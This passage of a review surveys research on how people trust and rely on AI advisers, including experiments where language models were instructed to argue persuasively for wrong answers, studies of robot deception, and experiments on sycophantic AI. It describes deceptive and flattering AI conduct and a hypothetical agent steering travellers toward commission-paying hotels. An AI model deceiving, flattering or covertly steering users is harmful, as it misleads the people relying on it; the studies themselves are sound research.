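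Trust was a somewhat better predictor of how much people watched a system. In the three eye-tracking studies in Patton's review, people who trusted a system more looked at it less, with an average correlation of −0.31. This matters for AI agents because a user who has already delegated a task mainly has to decide how closely to watch it. But glancing at a screen takes little effort, and a traveller who has to log in to an airline's website to check on the agent might behave differently.

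Much of this evidence is about older automation, but a recent experiment on AI advice found a similarly weak link. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) asked people to imagine working in a university's student support office and to predict from the records of 15 students whether each would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI gave a prediction for each student and was right in 11 of the 15 cases. Participants didn't learn whether they had been right until the end, and they rated their trust after the last case.

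Among the 298 people who finished, trust correlated at 0.25 with the agreement rate. It also correlated at 0.25 with the switch rate among those who had to answer before seeing the AI's prediction. The two rates correlated with each other at 0.70. People who said they knew little about the subject reported trusting the AI less, but relied on it just as much as the others.

These correlations probably understate the link between trust and reliance, because 15 decisions are only a rough measure of how much someone relies on an AI. If every participant had had the same 73% chance of accepting each prediction, luck alone would have given their agreement rates a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, and the actual figure was 12.5. Luck probably mattered somewhat less than this suggests, since some cases were easier than others, but it may still explain much of the difference between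 participants, and trust scores can't predict that part. An experiment with 100 decisions per person might find a stronger link.

Spillner and colleagues also found that measuring reliance can change it. Researchers can calculate a switch rate only if people answer before seeing the advice. In this experiment, answering first made people more likely to accept wrong advice, although some earlier studies had suggested the opposite. A switch rate measured this way may therefore not show how the same people would behave with an ordinary chatbot, which gives its answer straight away.

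*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) found a much stronger relationship. Participants worked through 30 problems with advice from a simulated AI. After each problem, they saw the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The study compared each rating with whether the person switched to the AI's answer the next time they disagreed with it. Across three versions of the experiment, two with lay people answering science questions and one with doctors diagnosing patients, the correlation between trust and the switch rate ranged from 0.80 to 0.95.

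These figures aren't directly comparable with 0.25. Srinivasan and Thomason pooled everyone's decisions, grouped them by trust level and correlated the levels with the average switch rate at each one. Averaging removes most of the variation between individual decisions. If each of the 11 trust levels had the same number of decisions, and the switch rate rose steadily from 30% at level 0 to 70% at level 10, trust would have a correlation of 1 with the average switch rates but only 0.25 with individual decisions. Pooling also mixes changes in one person's trust with differences between people, since someone who is always trusting supplies many of the decisions at high levels.

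Even so, doctors' reliance on the AI varied with their trust by enough to matter. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. Trust ratings may predict reliance better here because people gave them just before the next decision and had seen how well the AI was doing. A single rating at the end has to summarise the whole session.

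### Why trust and reliance diverge

People compare a system with their alternatives, including doing the task themselves. In Patton's own experiments, on tasks such as identifying hostile ships, people used automation more when they both trusted it more and had less confidence in themselves. Suppose an experienced traveller rates their trust in an agent 6 out of 7 and their own skill 7, while a first-time traveller rates their trust 4 and their own skill 2. The experienced traveller books the trip alone and the first-time traveller delegates it, so the person with less trust in the agent relies on it more.

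Several studies in Patton's review also found that people depend more on automation when their work becomes more demanding, although a few found the opposite. A traveller with one trip to arrange can compare the agent's prices with those on other websites, but an office assistant who has to arrange forty by the end of the day may accept whatever the agent finds, even if they trust it no more than the traveller does.

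Some people also rely on systems they distrust. Eckhardt and colleagues give the example of a judge who distrusts software that predicts whether offenders will commit another crime. The judge may still follow its predictions because nothing else is available, or because doing so shifts some of the responsibility to the software. Similarly, an employee may have to use an AI agent they distrust because their company requires everyone to book through it.

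Convenience can outweigh distrust even when better help is available. For *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight computer science graduate students. The students trusted teaching assistants more than AI, which they considered weak at mathematics and prone to making things up. But they used AI heavily and often avoided the teaching assistants for fear of looking incompetent or being a bother. One student called AI "terrible at math" but added, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option".

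Pal and colleagues conclude that trust depends on how competent and reliable a source seems, while reliance depends on social factors such as privacy and the fear of judgement. Their study included only eight students, too few to show how common this is, and relied on the students' own accounts of how they used AI. Trust and reliance may also be less independent than they seem. One student said that AI makes mistakes, "but I can check it privately without anyone judging me". Someone who uses AI often but checks its answers relies on it for ideas rather than for the truth, which is consistent with not trusting it much. Counting only how often students opened a chatbot would not capture this difference.

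### Trust scores that include something else

Some trust scores, like TAIGHA, include willingness to act, which makes trust and reliance look more closely related than they are. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) showed 59 nurses and 9 physicians 21 fictional patients each, ten with a correct AI recommendation and eleven with a wrong one. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation and rated, on a seven-point scale, how much they trusted it, how transparent they found it and how likely they were to act on it. The trust score was the average of the three ratings.

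An alpha of 0.87 to 0.96 doesn't show that the three questions measured only trust. A nurse who doubts a recommendation might rate it 2 for trust and 3 for transparency, but 7 for likelihood of acting on it because the ward is busy and no doctor is free. These answers average to a trust score of 4, the middle of the scale. Participants also answered the questions on the same screen as the decision, just after choosing whether to accept the recommendation, so some may have picked answers to match their choice.

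Choudhury and colleagues did report the decisions separately. Participants gave wrong recommendations trust scores about 0.8 points lower than correct ones, so they were at least somewhat suspicious of them. Yet they accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748). They also rejected 112 of 680 correct ones, including 26 cases in which they ran out of time. A hospital that saw only the trust scores might overestimate how often its staff would reject bad advice.

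Another mistake is to measure calibration by asking users about it. Rehman (2026), in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, surveyed 342 AI users in South Korea about a system of their choice. The survey measured "trust calibration" with three statements, including "I rely on the system appropriately", about whether users' trust matched the system's performance and whether they could judge when to trust it. Answers correlated at 0.63 with trust in the system and at 0.60 with reported reliance on it.

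These answers can't show whether anyone's trust was well calibrated, because Rehman had no information about how well the systems performed and didn't record which ones people had chosen. Few people would knowingly trust a system more than it deserves, since they would lower their trust as soon as they noticed. Users who overtrust a system will therefore tend to say their trust is about right, as will users whose trust is well calibrated. The correlation with trust should also make us doubt the measure. Among people who already trust a system too much, more trust means worse calibration, so a valid measure would go down as their trust went up.

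Rehman acknowledges the main limitations, describes the measure as perceived calibration and says that users may feel confident even when they trust too much. Rehman also concedes that the statement about relying "appropriately" may have increased the correlation with reliance. Perceived calibration could still be worth studying. Researchers could ask people how well they judge an AI's answers, then compare their replies with their $d'$ on a test. It would be useful to know if the most confident users were no better than the others.

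### Why researchers still need questionnaires

Although trust scores predict behaviour weakly, researchers still need questionnaires because behaviour alone doesn't show why people rely on an agent. Two travellers might both let an agent book every trip, one because it has never let them down and the other because their employer has banned the alternatives. Their agreement rates are identical until a rival agent becomes available or the employer changes its policy. Spillner and colleagues recommend measuring both trust and reliance, since users can have a high agreement rate with a system they consider untrustworthy.

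Researchers can't easily work out trust from behaviour either. Srinivasan and Thomason tried several ways to predict people's trust ratings from their interactions with an AI, but none reliably identified when trust was very high or very low. The ratings themselves were useful, though. When participants' trust rose above 8 out of 10, the AI gave reasons why its answer might be wrong, and they accepted wrong advice 10–23% less often at those moments than people who got no such reasons. Giving the reasons all the time worked less well. An agent could likewise ask users to rate their trust occasionally with a single question and, for example, suggest a check when a user seems too confident.

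Questionnaires are even more important for finding out what users think about honesty. A traveller might reject a hotel recommendation because they think it is a mistake, or because they think the agent is trying to earn a commission. RAIR, RSR and $d'$ would treat both rejections as the same decision, so the simplest way to learn the reason is to ask the traveller.

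## Experiments that vary how reliable the AI is

People who trust an AI system more tend to rely on it a little more, but this doesn't show whether their trust or reliance depends on how good the system is. To test this, researchers give some people a system that is usually right and others one that is often wrong, then compare how much each group trusts and follows it. Trust and reliance usually rise with reliability when people can see how often the system is right. Without that information, students in recent experiments found an AI adviser that had always been wrong as persuasive as one that had always been right.

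### Showing people how accurate a system is

In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) asked 1,994 people to predict whether speed daters would want to see their dates again. Participants made a prediction, saw a model's prediction and could then change their own. Some learned nothing about the model's accuracy, while others read that it had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time in an earlier test. Everyone saw the same predictions, so only this information varied between groups. The stated accuracy affected how often people adopted the model's prediction and how much they said they trusted it.

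Halfway through the 40 predictions, participants saw their own score and the model's, which was always 80%. After that, the model's stated accuracy had less effect on their trust. In a second experiment, it had almost no effect once people had seen the model get only 55% right. In a third experiment, the accuracy people observed affected their trust whatever the stated accuracy was. People also seemed to compare the model with themselves, and trusted it more if it had scored higher than they had, unless it had done much worse than its stated accuracy.

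The feedback screen made this easy by showing participants the model's score. They couldn't have worked it out themselves, because they never learned whether any single prediction was right. Few people who use an AI system see such a score.

Other early experiments also found that accuracy affects trust. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) compared systems that were right 97%, 76% and 3% of the time, with explanations of varying quality. People were more willing to move towards a system's answers when it was more accurate, and explanation quality had less effect. Yin and colleagues describe experiments by Yu and colleagues in a simulated factory, where users learned after each decision whether the system had been right. Users' trust settled at a level that reflected the system's accuracy, although failures affected trust more than successes did.

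A stated accuracy works a little like a person's reputation. In *How and why humans trust*, Hancock, Kessler and colleagues combined 338 studies of trust between people. In the experiments among them, a person's reputation and closeness to the truster best predicted how trustworthy that person seemed. But people can give such information too much weight. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), a study on detecting deception, people trusted a machine's predictions more when told it was 50% accurate than when told nothing about its accuracy, even though 50% is no better than chance on a question with two possible answers. The effect nearly disappeared when the researchers also explained the figure as a frequency.

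Changes in accuracy don't always affect trust ratings. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020), an image-detection system improved, got worse or stayed the same over several rounds, and the researchers found that these differences had no significant effect on trust. People who corrected the system's mistakes trusted it less than people who didn't, perhaps because correcting mistakes draws attention to them.

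### Five conversations with an adviser

The systems in these experiments gave short, fixed answers. A language model can also generate arguments for its answer, which might make users more or less likely to notice a mistake. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this with four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*

In the first, students answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0% to 100%. One question was whether the water level in a swimming pool goes up or down when someone in a canoe drops a rock from the canoe into the pool. It goes down, because the rock displaces its weight in water while it is in the canoe, but only its volume once it sinks. The students got 49% right, about the score expected from guessing.

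Each student then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, a language model from OpenAI, for up to five minutes per question, and answered them again. Jones and colleagues told the model which answer to defend in each conversation and allowed it to lie. They told students that it was "an advisor" and might not always be correct, but not that it was an AI system.

The first four conversations gave the adviser a track record. It defended the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. All four were about questions the student had answered confidently, two correctly and two incorrectly. In every group, the adviser agreed with the student twice and disagreed twice, so students couldn't judge it by how often it agreed with them.

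The fifth conversation, which served as the test, was about a question on which the student had little confidence. The adviser always argued for the other answer, so it was right about half the time, whatever its earlier record. Jones and colleagues counted how often students switched to the adviser's answer.

In the first experiment, 123 students saw the correct answer after each conversation. In the second, 128 students got no such feedback. The table shows how many switched in the fifth conversation.

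| Adviser's record | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

When students got feedback, they relied much more on the adviser that had always been right than on the one that had always been wrong. The result for the half-right adviser is less certain, because each group had only about 40 students and that adviser's 80% didn't differ clearly from either of the other figures. Without feedback, the adviser's record made no difference.

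A switching rate of 61% is high, even with feedback. When a question has only two answers, an adviser that has been wrong four times out of four gives you a reason to choose the answer it argues against. Some students might have switched anyway because they were close to guessing. Jones and colleagues estimated the chance of this as $(1-c)/2$, where $c$ is the student's initial confidence. Someone who is certain ($c = 1$) would never switch by chance, and someone with no idea ($c = 0$) would switch half the time. Average confidence was 21%, which gives a chance of about 40%. The switching rate with the always-wrong adviser was still significantly higher.

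Students with feedback did learn during the first four conversations. When the always-wrong adviser disagreed with them, it persuaded 56% in the first conversation but only 35% in the fourth. The always-right adviser's rate rose from 80% to 95%. The always-wrong adviser became more persuasive again in the fifth conversation, probably because students were much less sure of their own answers.

Students learned how far to trust the adviser in general, but not how to tell which of its answers were right. In the fifth conversation of the first experiment, it persuaded 76% of students when it was right and 82% when it was wrong, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Students answered 51% of these questions correctly before the conversation and 47% after it.

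Students without feedback were somewhat sensitive to false claims. In their first conversation, about a question they felt sure of, an adviser that disagreed with them persuaded 88% when it was right and 54% when it was wrong. Students with the always-wrong adviser therefore resisted it more often in the early conversations, but in the fifth they followed it as often as the other groups followed theirs. Jones and colleagues suggest that these students were sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. They may have needed someone else to confirm it.

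Across the experiments, people who said they had studied physics, logic or probability got more questions on those subjects right at first, but their knowledge didn't seem to help them resist the adviser. People who said they enjoyed thinking hard were somewhat harder to persuade.

### Talking people out of answers they were sure of

The first two experiments took place at different times, and students could hardly answer their final questions. Jones and colleagues addressed both problems in the third experiment, with 420 students. They randomly assigned who got feedback and chose a final question that the student had already answered correctly and with great confidence (95% on average). The adviser always argued for the wrong answer. Some students had conversations as before, while others saw a one-line hint from "the LLM Assistant" that named an answer without giving reasons.

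| Adviser's record | Conversation, with feedback | Conversation, no feedback | Hint, with feedback | Hint, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% | 25% | 19% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% | 6% | 16% |

Again, the adviser's record mattered only when students received feedback. Without feedback, the always-wrong adviser persuaded more students than the always-right one, though this difference could be due to chance.

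Well-founded trust can still lead people to make mistakes. These students had good reason to trust the adviser, because they had seen it give four right answers out of four. Yet 67% of them then gave up a correct answer they had been almost certain of. A traveller whose agent has booked four trips perfectly faces the same risk on the fifth.

Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models starts high and is "lost rather than gained", but the third experiment suggests that people can also gain trust if someone confirms that the adviser was right. The first two experiments fit their conclusion, because the always-right adviser persuaded about as many students with feedback as without, and only the other advisers lost influence. But the always-right adviser already had a 90% success rate without feedback, so it had little room to improve. In the third experiment it had more room,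 and its success rate was 29 percentage points higher with feedback than without. The always-wrong adviser's success rate was 27 points lower with feedback.

Conversations persuaded many more students than hints did (42% against 17% overall), but a good record made hints more persuasive too. This suggests that students mainly learned how good a source's answers were, and didn't need to build a relationship with it. Conversation also helped students tell good advice from bad. In the early rounds without feedback, a conversational adviser that disagreed with students persuaded 81% of them when it was right and 48% when it was wrong, while hints were no more persuasive when right than when wrong. This may be because an adviser that has to explain a wrong answer can give bad reasons for it.

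This protection depends on how sure people are of their own answer. Pooling the experiments, Jones and colleagues estimated that right answers were about 17 percentage points more persuasive than wrong ones among people who were 90% confident, but only about 1 point more among those who were 50% confident. Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy, since 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

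### Human advisers

The fourth experiment compared AI advisers with human ones. Its participants were American adults recruited online, with an average age of 37, and 263 of them received advice. Some talked to GPT-5, and others to a fellow participant who was told to defend a given answer. All 263 got feedback, and their adviser had been right either always or half the time.

Across all five conversations, people's final answer matched the AI adviser's 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time. In the final conversation, the AI persuaded 90% of people if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. Human advisers persuaded 51% and 45%, so a perfect record made no clear difference for them.

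This doesn't show that people prefer advice from a machine, because nobody told participants which kind of adviser they had. Even so, 94% of those who talked to GPT-5 guessed correctly. Those who talked to a person split about evenly between guessing a human and guessing an AI, and their guess made little difference to whether they followed the advice.

A likelier explanation is that the human advisers argued badly. Their messages were about a quarter as long as GPT-5's, and they often had to defend answers they didn't understand. Even when defending the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. One claimed that Mount Everest "isn't even a mile tall". Someone who hears such an argument and then learns that the answer was right may think the adviser was lucky. The study therefore compared a fluent AI with amateurs, and a human expert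 might do as well as the AI.

### What participants said about the adviser

After the last conversation, participants rated the adviser on several scales from 1 to 7, including how often it had said something wrong and how likely they would be to follow its recommendations in a real situation. Jones and colleagues call the second of these ratings "reliable", but it measures participants' intention to rely on the adviser.

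| Adviser's record | Often wrong (with feedback) | Often wrong (no feedback) | Would follow (with feedback) | Would follow (no feedback) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 3.0 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 4.5 |
| Right half the time | 4.6 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Always wrong | 5.6 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 3.9 |

When students got feedback, their ratings of how often the adviser was wrong closely followed its real record. Students without feedback could still tell that the always-right adviser was better than the other two, but they rated the half-right and always-wrong advisers the same. In the third experiment, students without feedback didn't show even this weak awareness and rated both advisers as wrong about equally often.

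The ratings of 4.0 may partly reflect the survey's design. The sliders started at 4, and participants only had to move them once before continuing, so students who didn't know how to answer could have left them near the middle.

As with other rating scales, the answers can show whether people ranked the advisers correctly, but not whether they knew how often each one was wrong. A question such as "In how many of the five conversations was the adviser wrong?" would have allowed a direct comparison with the actual number.

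Jones and colleagues point out that people's judgements were generally more sensitive to the adviser's quality than their behaviour was. For example, students who received feedback gave the always-wrong adviser only 2.5 when asked whether they would follow it in a real situation, yet 61% had just followed it. But these students were close to guessing before they changed their answers, and they gained nothing by being right, so they could sensibly refuse to follow the same adviser on a decision that mattered.

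### Mistaken, or told to mislead?

Participants also rated how likely it was that the adviser "made errors or had incorrect information", and how likely it was that someone had deliberately instructed it to argue for an incorrect answer. Every adviser that defended a wrong answer had in fact been instructed to do so. According to Jones and colleagues, the models could have answered correctly if asked to.

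Students in the first experiment, who got feedback, gave almost identical ratings to the two explanations:

| Adviser's record | Made errors | Instructed to argue for a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| Right half the time | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Always wrong | 5.7 | 5.9 |

The more often the adviser was wrong, the more likely both ignorance and malice seemed as explanations. Jones and colleagues conclude that people are poor at telling the two apart. If so, a user who catches an AI system working against them might think it was just careless. For example, if an agent steers a traveller towards hotels that pay commission, the traveller may think it overlooked the cheaper ones and just ask it to search again.

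The results support the narrower conclusion that students considered deliberate deception likely, rating it 5.9 out of 7, but didn't rule out honest error. The two questions didn't require them to choose. An adviser that repeats a falsehood on instruction also gives incorrect information, so a student who fully understood the situation could agree with both. The averages could also combine two groups of students, one certain that the adviser was mistaken and the other certain that it was lying.

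Some students may also have been suspicious from the start because the consent form warned them that the study involved some deception. This could help explain why they gave even the always-right adviser a score of 4.2 for having instructions to mislead. People who use a commercial assistant get no such warning and might suspect it less.

Feedback can show users that an answer is wrong, but not why. In the third experiment, students who talked to the adviser without feedback rated the always-wrong one as more deceptive than the always-right one, although they didn't rate it as wrong more often. Something in the conversations may have seemed dishonest to them even though they couldn't identify the errors. Even so, 48% gave up a correct answer. The second experiment found no such difference in ratings of deceptiveness, so the finding needs repeating.

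None of the four experiments included an adviser that was wrong by accident. To test whether people can tell a mistaken adviser from a deceptive one, researchers would need two advisers that give the same number of wrong answers, one by mistake and one deliberately. If people rated the second as more deceptive, that would suggest they can detect dishonesty as well as error.

### How far these results apply

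The finding that people don't learn without feedback comes only from students at one American university, whose average age was about 21. The older adults in the fourth experiment all got feedback. None of the participants earned anything for correct answers, so they had little reason to argue with the adviser or think for long. Conversations in the first experiment lasted just over a minute on average.

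Questions with two options also hide clues about how reliable an adviser is. Jones and colleagues discuss a study from 2000 in which people guessed the dates of historical events and learned to recognise poor advisers without seeing the right answers. An adviser who dates the US Constitution to 1450 is obviously unreliable, but one who picks the wrong option out of two may look reasonable. Most questions that people ask an AI system have more than two possible answers, so absurd mistakes may sometimes reveal that it is unreliable.

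The AI advisers were also instructed to persuade. An ordinary assistant that makes a mistake may express doubt or back down when the user objects. GPT-4.5 sometimes backed down despite its instructions, most often over a question about sourdough starter, but GPT-5 never did in 702 conversations. In the final conversation of the fourth experiment, the always-right AI adviser moved people's confidence towards its answer by an average of 82 percentage points, while similar studies typically find changes of 5 to 15 points. The differences between groups are therefore more informative than the percentages. Both models are more than a year old, and newer ones may be better at defending a wrong answer.

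Real assistants also differ much less than these advisers did. Five answers with feedback are enough to distinguish an adviser that is always right from one that is always wrong. But if one assistant is right 90% of the time and another 98%, then 59% of people who check five answers from the first will find no mistakes ($0.9^5 \approx 0.59$), and 90% of people who check five from the second will find none. Most people who check five answers from each would find no mistakes from either, although the first assistant makes five times as many. Users need to check many more answers to learn how reliable a system is when it is usually right.

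Whether users learn how well an agent did depends on the task. A traveller finds out at the airport whether an agent booked the flight, but may never discover that a cheaper one was available. They could therefore come to judge the agent's reliability accurately for bookings but not for price comparisons, and give it a single trust rating for both.

### When the advice gets worse

An AI system can also become less reliable while people are using it, for example after a faulty update. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, studied this with 131 people who sorted either geometric shapes into two types or pictures into real and AI-generated ones. They first sorted the images alone, then again at least a day later with advice from a simulated AI. The advice was right about 90% of the time at first, then 75%, 60% and 45% in three successive blocks, before returning to 90%.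 Participants rated their trust and distrust five times along the way.

The paper contradicts itself about how these ratings changed. According to its abstract, trust rose and distrust fell after the advice got worse. *Is a distrust instruction helpful when interacting with a fallible AI?*, an earlier conference abstract by Peters, reported the same. But the full paper's results, discussion and conclusion report that trust fell, distrust rose, and neither returned to its earlier level when the advice improved. A summary by TRR 318, the research centre that ran the project, quotes Peters as saying that participants "trusted the AI less and less".

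A fall in trust is more plausible, because Peters and Scharlau had predicted it and most earlier research would suggest it. However, the paper reports a positive coefficient for the change in trust, which would normally mean a rise. Until someone corrects the paper or reanalyses the data, it is weak evidence for either direction and doesn't prove that people trust an AI more as its advice gets worse.

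The results for behaviour are clearer. Advice improved participants' sorting overall, but their performance dropped when the advice got worse and recovered fully when it improved. They accepted 86% of the correct advice and 45% of the wrong advice. They could partly judge the images themselves, which may be why they rejected bad advice more often than the students in Jones and colleagues' study who talked to advisers without feedback.

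Peters and Scharlau also tested whether a warning would help. Before the session with advice, they told half of the participants that the AI's errors could be obvious to humans, and to be cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on it. They told the other half that the AI generally performed well and that they should use its advice. The warning made almost no difference. People who received it accepted 44% of the wrong advice, compared with 46% in the other group. They also benefited slightly less from correct advice, so their overall improvement was a little smaller (0.85 against 0.89 on $d'$, which measures how well they could tell the two kinds of image apart). The warning seemed to help in only one of the study's four parts.

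*Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports a more successful experiment. Participants judged patterns of dark and light cells, and a simulated AI gave wrong advice about one kind of pattern. In the first phase, people without AI help misjudged 4% of those patterns, compared with 35% for people who had the AI's advice but no warning and 32% for those who had both. In the second phase, the rates were 6% for people who had never had the AI's help, 24% for those who had not been warned and 15% for those who had. The warning made little difference in the first phase and more in the second, but even then people who had received it made more than twice as many of these errors as those who had never had the AI's help.

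Many chatbots display a similar notice that they can make mistakes. A general warning gives users a reason to check answers but doesn't help them decide which ones, so someone who takes it seriously may reject good advice along with bad. The timing of the warning may also matter. Peters and Scharlau gave theirs once, before the task began, and cite a 2024 study in which a disclaimer that stayed visible throughout did reduce overreliance.

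## Experiments on lying, flattery and admitted uncertainty

Users can learn how accurate an AI system is if someone shows them the right answers. Its honesty is harder to judge because it depends on what the system believes. Most people will say that a machine lied if they know from a story what it believed. In a real conversation they have to guess what the AI believes, and their ratings seem to depend more on agreement, tone and confident wording than on its honesty.

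### Whether people think a machine can lie

*Can a Robot Lie?* (Kneer, 2021) gave 333 people in the United States a story about Ken, a hotel receptionist. A guest asks to speak to the manager. Ken thinks the manager is in her office and doesn't want to be disturbed, so he says she isn't in the hotel. In some versions Ken is an experienced employee, and in others he is an advanced robot that can make its own decisions. His answer is false in some versions and accidentally true in others, where the manager has gone out without Ken knowing. The table shows how many participants said that Ken lied.

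| Ken's answer | Human Ken | Robot Ken |
|---|---|---|
| False | 92% | 92% |
| True by accident | 75% | 64% |

The gap between 75% and 64% could be due to chance. Participants also blamed the robot as much as the human, and in every version about three-quarters or more said Ken intended to deceive the guest. Most apparently decided whether Ken had lied by comparing his words with his beliefs, as the MASK benchmark does with language models. The truth of his answer still mattered somewhat, since fewer people called the accidentally true answer a lie and they blamed Ken less for it.

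This seems to conflict with the first study by Chita-Tegmark and colleagues, in which many people thought "truthful" could not describe any robot. But Kneer allowed only yes-or-no answers, so anyone who doubted that robots have beliefs had to put that doubt aside. Ken also talks and has a reason to mislead. When Chita-Tegmark and colleagues described a robot that talked and broke a promise, few people thought honesty didn't apply to it.

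With a real agent, no narrator tells the user what the agent thinks. A traveller who reads that no cheaper hotels are available can't see whether the agent believes it, and the students in Jones and colleagues' study couldn't easily tell whether an adviser was wrong by mistake or on purpose. People seem to have a workable idea of what a lying machine would be, but they lack the evidence to recognise one.

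People also object to deception that involves no false statement. Neuroscience News' *Robot Deception* describes an experiment in which 498 people each read about one of three kinds of deceptive robot. The first deceived people in ways that included lying, the second seemed to have a capacity it lacked, and the third hid a capacity it had. Participants considered the third kind of deception the worst, both the most deceptive and the one they approved of least. An agent that never said anything false could therefore still seem dishonest if users discovered, for example, that it had been recording their calls.

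### Dishonesty compared with failure

In the stories used by McGrath and colleagues, an assistant that hid its sponsors lost about as much trust as one that gave poor advice. Ullman and Malle found that moral trust changed less than performance trust when a robot's behaviour changed. Participants in both studies only read about the machines.

In *Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (Jelínek and Fischer, 2023), participants played a guessing game in person with a 32-centimetre-tall humanoid robot, which an operator controlled behind the scenes. The robot acted out or described words, and the participant had to guess them to win a chocolate. After some cooperative rounds, the robot became mean and played against its partner. It then admitted its faults, showed remorse and behaved well again. Participants filled in the MDMT after each of five stages.

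Moral trust fell significantly after the robot turned on its partner (p = 0.003), but performance trust did not change significantly (p = 0.07). A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real effect, and researchers usually call a difference significant when the p-value is below 0.05. Technical problems with the robot spoiled ten of the 24 sessions, so the results come from only 14 people and are weak evidence that bad conduct damages moral trust but not performance trust.

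Performance trust may well have fallen too, since a p-value of 0.07 is compatible with a sizeable effect in a sample of 14 people. If the tests were standard two-sided ones, performance trust changed by about half a standard deviation and moral trust by about one. With 14 people, a test would miss a real change of half a standard deviation more than half the time. Jelínek and Fischer didn't test whether moral trust fell more than performance trust.

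The robot in the game also never lied. It was unkind and disloyal, which is closer to a lack of goodwill than to dishonesty. It didn't simply play badly at any stage either, so the experiment can't compare dishonesty with incompetence. A better design would randomly assign people to a robot that fails, one that lies or one that does neither, with at least several dozen people in each group.

Overall trust rose again after the apology (p = 0.01). Because the robot also started to behave well, we can't tell whether the apology or the better conduct caused the rise, and trust might have recovered somewhat with time alone. An apology or explanation may work less well after a lie, because users have to take the word of the system that lied to them. If an agent says it missed the cheaper hotels because its list was out of date, the traveller has little more reason to believe this than the original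 claim. Conduct that the traveller can check, such as a series of price comparisons that match other websites, would be better evidence.

### Flattery that raises trust

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to flatter users excessively or tell them they are right whether or not they are. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested how it affects users in three experiments with 2,405 Americans.

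Two of the experiments, with 804 and 801 people, used stories from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Participants imagined being the writer and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people talked with GPT-4o for eight rounds about a conflict from their own lives. The researchers instructed the model to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" for some participants and as the opposite for others.

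Participants then rated the AI on ten items from the MDMT. Cheng and colleagues combined six into a moral trust score (moral, truthful, considerate, genuine, has integrity and has goodwill) and the other four into a performance trust score (dependable, capable, consistent and meticulous). The table shows how users of the flattering AI differed from users of the critical AI in the experiment with real conflicts.

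| Rating | Scale | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Moral trust | 0–7 | +0.45 |
| Performance trust | 0–7 | +0.43 |
| Quality of the responses | 1–7 | +0.46 |
| Would use the AI again | 1–7 | +0.61 |
| "My behaviour was right" | 1–7 | +1.03 |
| Willing to repair the relationship | 1–7 | −0.49 |

Moral trust rose by 9% and performance trust by 8%. These are modest increases, each about 0.3 of a standard deviation, judging by the confidence intervals. They are nearly equal, although a system's agreement with someone's account of a quarrel is little evidence of whether it is dependable or meticulous. Both kinds of trust also increased in the experiments with stories.

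The critical AI told people that their behaviour was unacceptable, so its lower scores may reflect a dislike of condemnation as much as a liking for flattery. Cheng and colleagues didn't test a neutral version because they found that people often took neutral replies as approval. The flattering AI could also have scored higher on moral trust because it seemed kinder, and the published results don't give the ratings for "truthful" separately.

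Participants' comments suggest that kindness isn't the whole explanation. Many described the flattering AI as "objective", "fair" or "honest", and such remarks were about as common among its users as among those of the critical AI. In the experiment with real conflicts, nobody can know which users were right, but the flattering AI's support was no evidence either way, because it was instructed to support them whatever they had done.

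### Why agreement can look like truthfulness

Users who can't look up an answer have little to compare it with except their own opinion. Suppose a traveller has quarrelled with a friend over a cancelled trip and is 80% sure of being in the right. The traveller thinks that the AI is equally likely to be a good judge, whose verdicts are right 90% of the time, or a poor one, whose verdicts are no better than a coin toss. The chance that a good judge would agree with the traveller is

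$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$$

A poor judge would agree half the time. If the AI agrees, the probability that it is a good judge rises from 50% to 60%, because 0.74/(0.74 + 0.50) ≈ 0.60. If it disagrees, the probability falls to 34%. The traveller isn't being vain, because people who are fairly sure of something should think better of a source that confirms it.

The mistake is to overlook the possibility that the AI agrees with everyone. Suppose the traveller thinks the AI is equally likely to be a good judge or a flatterer that always agrees. Agreement then lowers the probability that it is a good judge from 50% to 43%, because a good judge sometimes disagrees and a flatterer never does. The same reply can therefore raise or lower a user's rating of the AI's truthfulness, depending on whether the user has considered flattery.

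Many people expect software to be impartial, which may keep them from considering that it could be flattering them. In the experiment with 801 people, flattery had more influence on participants who thought their adviser was objective.

### Flattery that lowers trust

Users can become suspicious when an AI flatters them about facts. Carro (2024), in *Flattering to Deceive*, asked 100 people three questions, including which month Napoleon died in. Half used the standard ChatGPT, and half used a version that agreed with any answer they proposed. They had to consult the AI on the first question but could choose whether to use it for the other two. Of the 50 people with the standard version, 47 used it and followed it throughout, compared with 29 of the 50 with the flattering version.

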